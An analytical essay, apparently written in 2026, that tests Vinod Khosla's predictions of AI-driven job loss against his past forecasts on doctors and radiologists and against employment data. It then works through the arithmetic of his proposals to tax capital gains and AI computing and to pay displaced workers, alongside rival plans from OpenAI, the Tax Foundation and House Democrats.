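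The score of 41.3 per cent isn't directly comparable with Khosla's 80 per cent, because the index counts whole projects and he is talking about shares of the work. Suppose a project has ten steps, a mistake in any of them spoils it, and an agent gets each one right with the same independent probability $p$. The agent then completes a share $p^{10}$ of projects. A score of 2.5 per cent corresponds to a $p$ of about 69 per cent, and 41.3 per cent to about 92 per cent. Real projects are messier, but an agent could in the same way do most of the work in most projects and still spoil more than half of them. The intern stage makes sense for the same reason, since a person who catches the one bad step saves the project.

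Neither test covers physical work, where the forecast for 2030 is weakest. Khosla insisted at Stanford that he meant "all jobs", including those of farm workers and line cooks. Yet in his 2024 essay he put robots perhaps five to ten years behind software, and in June 2026 he still expected their "ChatGPT moment" to be a couple of years away, according to the interview *Vinod Khosla’s Warning for India’s IT Industry* (2026). That would leave about two years before 2030 to turn a breakthrough into a machine that can do most of a cook's work. The date is plausible for desk work but looks too early for the whole economy.

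### What has happened to jobs so far

There is little sign yet of displacement on anything like this scale. Writing for Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) reports a survey of thousands of senior executives, 90 per cent of whom said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent through 2029. Together those two figures imply about 0.6 per cent less labour:

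$$\frac{1.008}{1.014} \approx 0.994$$

Khosla's forecast for 2035 is about eighty times as large. But the executives answered before the models of autumn 2026 came out, and they may have overlooked the people their companies never hired.

Early cuts at individual firms also don't show up clearly in averages. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey cut 40 per cent of the staff at Block, a financial technology company, and said AI had changed what it takes to run a business. Block is weak evidence about AI, because a chief executive has reason to cite AI rather than admit to having hired too many people. Other companies may still follow its example, whatever the cause of the cuts.

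Business surveys from later in the year show adoption well behind capability. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, rising to over 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Any use counts in the Census figures, so a firm that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

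None of this refutes Khosla, because he does not expect mass lay-offs before 2030. He and the sceptics both predict a calm labour market in 2026. Job figures from the firms and occupations that adopted AI earliest would distinguish between the two views better than national totals. If those firms keep hiring as AI takes over most of their tasks, that would cast serious doubt on the sequence he predicts.

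### Khosla's record on doctors and radiologists

Khosla's forecasts about medicine are a better test of his judgment, because he has been attaching dates to them since 2012 and some of those dates have passed.

| Date of forecast | What Khosla expected | Due |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Software on a phone gives far more accurate medical opinions than the average doctor did in 2012 | 2022 to 2027 |
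| After 2012 | Automation displaces up to 80% of doctors' diagnostic and prescription work | 2025 |
| April 2017 | AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2022 |
| June 2019 | Radiologists who still practise are "killing patients every day" | 2029 |
| June 2026 | Nobody needs a human doctor except for surgery and similar procedures | 2031 |

The first forecast comes from Khosla Ventures' essay *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* (10 January 2012), which also appeared on TechCrunch. Khosla admits in the essay that the idea began as a flippant answer at a talk about energy. He expected software to start with second opinions ("in three years? Or seven?"), then assist doctors, and later outdo all but the best of them. He said this depended on continued investment and on the American Medical Association not blocking it. He thought the top 10 or 20 per cent of doctors would be needed for at least two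 more decades, and that others would have more time for empathy and advice. This is more moderate than his line that "we won't need the average doctor".

Khosla's moderation did not last. That August he gave the keynote at a health conference in San Francisco. Davis Liu (2012), a primary care doctor, wrote about it under the headline *Technology Will Replace 80 Percent of Docs*. KQED quotes the later forecast for 2025. The five-year deadline for radiologists comes from a podcast that CNBC covered. UCLA Health (2017) dates that coverage to 7 April 2017 in a newsletter urging radiologists to "befriend machine learning". In June 2019 Khosla told an audience in Toronto that "radiologists are toast" and gave them ten years, according to AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist* (2019).

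Khosla's own later statements show that both forecasts whose dates have fully passed were wrong. In March 2026 he listed physicians and radiologists among the people whose jobs AI would be capable of doing from about 2030, which implies that radiologists did not become obsolete in 2022. The 2025 forecast is harder to refute because it said "up to 80 per cent", which any smaller share would satisfy. But if software had taken over most of doctors' diagnosing and prescribing in 2025, he would hardly have said in 2026 that the replacement of most doctors was five years away.

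The 2012 essay has proved more accurate. Millions of people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms, much as Khosla imagined. When he broke his wrist in 2026, he sent the X-ray to ChatGPT. His surgeon agreed with its advice and skipped the first consultation. Khosla nevertheless says that general chatbots are wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time when they judge how urgently a patient needs care, and adds that people are bad at this too. He says that a specialised system reduces the error rate to zero, which would be remarkable in any branch of medicine, but he has a family interest in the system because it comes from his son's company.

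He also had a financial interest in radiology. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli start-up that offered to read any scan in India for a dollar, as he said in Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (2017). India had too few radiologists, and patients could wait a week for a report, so the software mainly shortened the wait there. In richer countries, cheap readings may lead doctors to order more scans, and radiologists also advise colleagues and carry out procedures such as biopsies. A program can therefore be very good at reading images without eliminating the profession.

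In 2017 Khosla predicted that AI would displace radiologists within five years, and in 2026 he predicts the same for most doctors. AI is far more capable now than it was in 2017, so the second forecast need not fail as the first did. His record is more reason to doubt his dates than his sense of where the technology is going.

### Whether new work will appear

Khosla's critics expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones. Lichtenberg reports that Morgan Stanley predicted new roles such as chief AI officer and computational geneticist, and that Deutsche Bank's AI research tool forecast 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created by 2030. The World Economic Forum had published the same two numbers in its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, so the tool may only have been repeating them. The historical argument that Andreessen made in 2014 is stronger.

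Khosla told Harris, much as he had said then, that earlier inventions amplified people's abilities, whereas AI will surpass people at almost everything. At the Washington forum he had been less sure whether new kinds of jobs would appear: "Maybe, maybe not. I don't know."

He then told Harris that he thinks the most likely outcome for 2035 is far fewer corporate jobs but 50 million more "micro-entrepreneurs" in the United States, who bake muffins, grow flowers, carve wood or walk dogs for customers who prefer a human. He concedes a good deal to his critics by predicting so much new work. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if half of them lost their jobs or most of their hours, these small businesses could occupy more than half of those affected.

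The critics' other argument is that companies, professions and governments will be slow to use what AI can do. Khosla largely agrees about governments. Munis reports that he called politics the "single biggest danger to AI adoption" and cited a New York bill that would ban AI from giving medical or legal advice. He expects companies that are slow to adopt AI to lose their customers to new ones. About 25 companies drop out of the Fortune 500 each year, and he told the Stanford audience that the rate would at least triple or quadruple by 2035. New companies could well displace old ones this way in software or retail, where customers switch easily, but this is much less likely in hospitals, schools and government offices, which employ a large share of the people whose work he expects AI to do.

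Harris asked how an unemployed radiologist or truck driver would pay for these handmade goods and personal services. Khosla replied that people would earn income by selling them, and that from the 2030s AI would make many necessities nearly free, with a doctor costing about a dollar an hour. The customers would still need an income to buy the goods and services.

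## The 2026 proposals to tax capital and pay displaced workers

Khosla bases his recent proposals on a prediction about voters. Lichtenberg reports that he said on Fortune's podcast in March 2026 that "you can't leave 80% of the population behind" because "they will revoke capitalism if that happens." He had been saying for a decade that capitalism exists by permission of democracy, but had not said what would maintain that permission. Between October 2025 and June 2026, he specified taxes, amounts and a starting date.

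The prediction is uncertain, because people who lose their jobs can no longer strike, which leaves voting as their main leverage, and a majority angry with capitalism may still disagree about what to do. Khosla does not take a good outcome for granted. Lichtenberg reads his July 2026 reply to Elon Musk, that abundance depends on politics, as a warning that producing abundance and sharing it are separate problems. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Silicon Valley legend Vinod Khosla has 'no plans to leave California'*, Khosla expects a "massive drive for structural change" to begin in the early 2030s and would be surprised if no change came before 2040. But he also expects the large lay-offs between 2030 and 2040, so by his own timeline many people could lose their jobs years before any help arrives.

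### A public stake in every listed company

At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference, Khosla thought aloud about the American government taking a tenth of every public company and putting the shares in "a national pool for the people". President Trump had arranged for the government to take 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and Khosla said "I wondered if it wasn't a good idea", according to The American Bazaar. In October 2025 several outlets reported that he wanted the government to own a tenth of every public company, among them The Hans India, in *Vinod Khosla Proposes 10% Government Stake in All US Companies* (2025).

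If the companies are worth $70 trillion and the pool pays out 4 per cent of its value each year, a tenth of the shares would yield $280 billion, or about $820 for each of 340 million Americans. That is not much to live on, but the payment would grow with the value of companies, which fits Khosla's view that income is moving from labour to capital. The government would need $7 trillion to buy the shares. If it took them without paying, every existing shareholder would lose a tenth of their holding, including people saving for a pension. OpenAI was still private at the time, so a rule for public companies would have left out Khosla's best-known investment.

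### No income tax below $100,000

By February 2026 Khosla had turned to tax, writing in an X post reproduced by TechSpot that the country could "easily eliminate bottom 125 million taxpayers from the tax rolls" and stay revenue neutral, meaning the government would collect as much in total as before. He would replace the lost revenue by taxing capital gains, the profits from selling assets, at the same rates as ordinary income and making "a few other tweaks". These included ending investors' tax-free borrowing and their right to carry old losses forward against later gains.

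In March he proposed a threshold of $100,000 a year, starting in 2030, and estimated that 123 million people would benefit. *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying, "All income is ordinary income." Leaving aside a few smaller taxes, the top federal rate is 20 per cent on profits from assets held for over a year and 37 per cent on wages. An investor who makes $10 million by selling shares held that long therefore owes about $2 million, while an executive paid a $10 million salary owes nearly $3.7 million.

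Khosla accepts that the lower rate encourages growth, but he thinks a country made rich by AI can give up some growth for equity, as he did in his 2024 essay. He would pay more tax himself, which counts against the harsh reading of his 2016 remark about "bribing the population". He also thinks the promise would win elections, since the people who benefit are "the voters". Fortune (2026) reports that at the forum in Washington that month, Senator Maria Cantwell would not take up the idea of restructuring the tax code and said Congress was "a little better at the near term".

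The slogan is unclear about what happens at the threshold. Under the 2025 rules, a single person with an income of $100,000 and no special deductions owes about $13,400. If only people with incomes up to $100,000 were exempt, a $1,000 raise would leave that person owing more than $13,000 in tax. Congress could avoid this by exempting everyone's first $100,000, but then the rich would get the tax cut too and the plan would cost far more.

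Gioino estimates that households below $100,000 pay "at most" $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in federal income tax, which is much too high even as a ceiling. A single person on $50,000 owes about $3,900, and if all 125 million taxpayers owed that much, the total would be about $490 billion. Many owe nothing. Gioino cites an estimate by the Tax Policy Center, a research group, that about 76 million households will pay no federal income tax for 2025. In IRS statistics for 2022, about three-quarters of tax returns had incomes below about $100,000, and they accounted for roughly an eighth of all income tax. An eighth of the current $2.6 trillion is about $325 billion, a more realistic cost for the exemption.

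Khosla's exemption covers only income tax, so workers would still pay the payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare. As viewfromthepeak explains in *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, the worker and the employer each pay 7.65 per cent of most wages. On $50,000, the worker's half is $3,825, nearly as much as the income tax. The employer's half makes a worker more expensive than a machine that costs the same as the worker's wage. Khosla complained about this kind of rule in 2014.

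The larger problem is that an income tax cut does little for someone with no wages. Under the March plan, an accountant earning $80,000 would save about $9,000 a year, while a colleague who lost the same job to AI and found no other work would save nothing. The plan helps people who keep their jobs, so it does not address the emergency Khosla uses to justify it.

### What a higher tax on capital gains would raise

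The Tax Policy Center estimates that the federal government collected about $271 billion in 2025 from long-term capital gains and qualified dividends, which get the same low rates, according to viewfromthepeak. If investors paid 20 per cent on all of it, the gains and dividends came to about $1,355 billion. Taxing the same amount at 37 per cent would bring in, in billions of dollars,

$$1{,}355 \times 0.37 - 271 \approx 230$$

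more than now. This is a rough figure, because some investors pay less than the top rate and gains rise and fall with the stock market. It covers about 70 per cent of the $325 billion that the exemption would cost. Khosla's "tweaks" would have to supply the rest, so he is wrong that revenue neutrality would be easy, but he is not wildly wrong.

The estimate assumes, though, that investors would sell as much as before, and they would have good reason to sell less. Investors owe tax on a gain only when they sell. Someone who bought shares for $200,000 that are now worth $1 million would owe $160,000 on selling them at a 20 per cent rate and $296,000 at 37 per cent, but would owe nothing while keeping them. An owner who needs cash can borrow against the shares instead. When the owner dies, the law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at their price at that time, so nobody pays income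 tax on the $800,000 gain. Tax lawyers call this rule "stepped-up basis", and the strategy is nicknamed "buy, borrow, die".

If investors respond to the higher rate by selling a share $r$ less, the extra revenue in billions becomes

$$1{,}355 \times [0.37(1 - r) - 0.20]$$

If sales fall by 20 per cent, the extra revenue drops from $230 billion to about $130 billion, and if they fall by 46 per cent it disappears. Some of the fall would be temporary, since investors would rush to sell before the new rate began and then sell less for a while. But as long as the taxable gain is wiped out at death, owners who never sell can avoid the higher rate altogether.

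These untaxed gains are large. Gioino cites a study that found American households made about $116 trillion in capital gains between 1954 and 2021 and reported less than a fifth of that on their tax returns as gains from sales. The rest includes gains on homes that qualify for an exemption, in retirement accounts, and on shares their owners have not yet sold, so not all of it is tax avoidance. Still, a higher rate on sales would not apply to most of the growth in American wealth.

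Equal rates alone would make the "buy, borrow, die" strategy more valuable, because there would be more tax to avoid. Lichtenberg, however, writes that Khosla's proposal "directly targets" the strategy. Khosla's February suggestion about borrowing would partly address the problem. Taxing gains at death would do more, because owners could postpone the tax but not escape it, and so would gain much less by waiting.

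### Paying displaced workers first

In June 2026 Khosla published a fuller plan in the Financial Times. He still wanted to tax capital gains more heavily, which he expected to raise $400 billion a year, but the money would now go first to displaced workers and then, as rebates, to people with incomes below $75,000. He added a 20 per cent levy on AI computing and robot labour, nearly free medical, teaching and legal services, and a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that the state owns on behalf of its citizens. In *Refounding America*, an article for The Information, he describes tax reform as part of "a renegotiation of society's basic economic contract".

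Putting displaced workers first corrects the main fault of the March plan. The $400 billion is harder to accept. A rate increase of 17 percentage points would raise that much only if taxable gains and dividends were about $2.4 trillion a year, and the 2025 figures imply roughly $1.4 trillion. The gap could close by the 2030s if AI makes companies much more valuable, as Khosla expects, but only if their owners sell. A government that spent the money on displaced workers would also need another way to pay for the income tax exemption.

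Shared among 10 million displaced workers, $400 billion comes to $40,000 each, a decent income. But Khosla thinks unemployment or underemployment might reach 50 per cent by 2035, which would be about 85 million people. They would get $4,700 each, less than half of even the $10,000 he thinks might buy a good life in 2040, and nothing would be left for the rebates.

The levy on AI would not make up the difference if AI becomes as cheap as Khosla expects. If a worker costs $100 and software does the same work for $30, a 20 per cent levy raises the software's cost to $36. The firm still replaces the worker, and the government collects $6 for every $100 of lost pay. If the software's price then falls to $3, the government collects 60 cents. Firms might use more software as it got cheaper, which would raise more revenue, but Khosla doubts that use in doctors' work and accounting would grow as fast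 as prices fell. The levy would raise the most money, relative to lost wages, where AI was only slightly cheaper than people.

Even a very successful version of the plan would replace only a small part of the wages at stake. Suppose the taxes together raised $1 trillion a year. If capital gains supplied $400 billion, the levy would have to supply $600 billion, which means companies would have to spend $3 trillion a year on AI computing and robots. Compared with the $15 trillion of labour income that Khosla says will mostly go away, the money amounts to

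$$\frac{1}{15} \approx 6.7\%$$

Divided among 340 million people, the money comes to about $2,900 each per year, or roughly $245 a month. If prices fell by 90 per cent, $2,900 would buy what $29,000 buys now, so the plan could work in Khosla's best case. It would not work if wages disappeared before prices fell, or if rent stayed at today's level.

The free services would help people if prices fell slowly, because a person with no income could still see an AI doctor. But people would also need money for rent, and the levy would make the services more expensive to provide unless the government exempted them.

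### The Tax Foundation's objections

In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, published days before Khosla's June plan, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) argued against special tax rules for AI. They work at the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low rates on a broad range of income. They name Khosla among those calling for drastic cuts to workers' taxes, and their objections also apply to his later proposals.

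One objection to taxing computing, or the units of text that AI models process, is that it penalises companies for adopting a useful technology. The best reply is that the tax code already favours machines. Employers and workers together pay 15.3 per cent in payroll tax on most wages, while software carries no comparable tax, so a tax on AI could restore the balance. Representative Greg Casar of Texas makes a similar case for his proposed AI tax, which would help "cancel out the tax break" that companies get when they automate a job, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

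This reply justifies some tax on AI that replaces workers, but Khosla's levy would also fall on AI that replaces nobody, such as a program that searches for new drugs. Cutting the payroll tax would restore the balance more precisely, but it would reduce government revenue. Bunn and Muresiano would rather rely on existing taxes, and point out that investors in AI companies may owe capital gains tax when they sell. That is true, but investors can delay the tax by not selling, which is also a problem with Khosla's plan. Casar argues, according to Common Dreams, that a tax on AI use raises money even if employers fire people before AI companies make a profit.

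Bunn and Muresiano also doubt that a government could tell who had lost a job to AI. They cite Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Few eligible people used it, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular lay-off. AI presents the same difficulty, since companies that blame it for their cuts are often in financial trouble or hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that some members of Congress want large employers to report AI-related lay-offs to the Department of Labor. That would give officials better statistics, but employers would still decide which lay-offs to attribute to AI.

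It would be better for the government to pay anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, and to pay more when unemployment is high. Bunn and Muresiano prefer to improve ordinary unemployment insurance, so they and Khosla could easily agree on this. Neither approach helps graduates who never get a first job because AI does the junior work. Khosla's rebates for people with incomes below $75,000 would reach those graduates, which is a good reason not to leave the rebates until last.

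### OpenAI's fund and the token tax

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Fortune (2026) cited it alongside Khosla's March proposals as a sign of an emerging consensus in Silicon Valley. Like Khosla, OpenAI wants a public wealth fund, and it suggests paying the fund's returns directly to citizens. But the paper does not settle where the fund's money would come from, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own nearly 10 per cent of those companies after four years, roughly the stake Khosla mused about in 2025, and its stake would keep growing.

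Casar and two other U.S. House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August. Large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of the tokens their models process or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Osmonbekov explains that these rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent and increase as it rises above that. Khosla's levy is ten times the bill's opening rate on tokens. The bill's rising rates suit uncertain forecasts better, because companies would pay little if the lay-offs never came.

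The sponsors would spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care. Rep. Greg Casar wants to create jobs "at the same pace AI eliminates them", according to an article on his office's website. Khosla would rather see the need to work disappear. For someone who wants a job, or who lives where the cheap goods Khosla predicts have not arrived, a government wage may be worth more than a rebate. These jobs would also cover some care work that robots cannot yet do.

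### The California billionaire tax

Khosla has no sympathy for a tax proposed in his own state, California. A health workers' union wants Californians worth more than $1 billion to pay a one-time tax of 5 per cent on all their assets, which they could spread over five years. Supporters expect it to raise $100 billion, mainly to replace federal money for health care. Khosla would owe $130 million, based on his 2020 net worth of $2.6 billion.

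Khosla calls the tax "silly" and compares the state to a junkie who wants one more shot. According to Lichtenberg, he argues that billionaires will leave and take decades of future tax payments with them, and that even those who expect the measure to fail will leave because they fear another one. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have already taken steps to cut ties with California. Khosla says he is staying.

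The argument is reasonable against a state tax. If the departures cost California $5 billion a year, they would cancel out the $100 billion in twenty years. The argument is weaker against a federal tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and Khosla is consistent in preferring to act nationally. But the two taxes also differ in when a founder would have to pay. The California tax, which Khosla opposes, would apply to shares the founder has never sold, while equal rates on capital gains would cost nothing until a sale, so billionaires could put off paying by holding on to their shares.

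### "This isn't redistribution"

Khosla's June plan is redistribution in the ordinary sense of the word, though he says, "This isn't redistribution." By his figures, people who make more than $10 million a year pay 40 per cent of all capital gains tax. He would raise that tax and send the money to people who have lost their jobs or have incomes below $75,000. In March he recommended his earlier version because it would bring a "much fairer distribution of income".

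Khosla's description of parts of the plan has some merit. Taxing wages and capital gains at the same rates would end a tax advantage for capital gains, and a person could support that without wanting to make incomes more equal. A sovereign wealth fund could also pay citizens as owners, much as a company pays its shareholders. But the state needs assets to put in the fund, and Norway used oil money. If the United States used taxes on the rich or shares taken from investors, it would be redistributing wealth once, at the start, instead of income every year.

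In 2014 Khosla called redistribution a last resort, and he may now avoid the word because he thinks voters dislike it. His wording still affects how the payments should work. If they compensate people for losing a job, the government can stop paying when a person finds another one. If they are the public's share of AI profits, a person should keep receiving them after going back to work, and they should grow with those profits.
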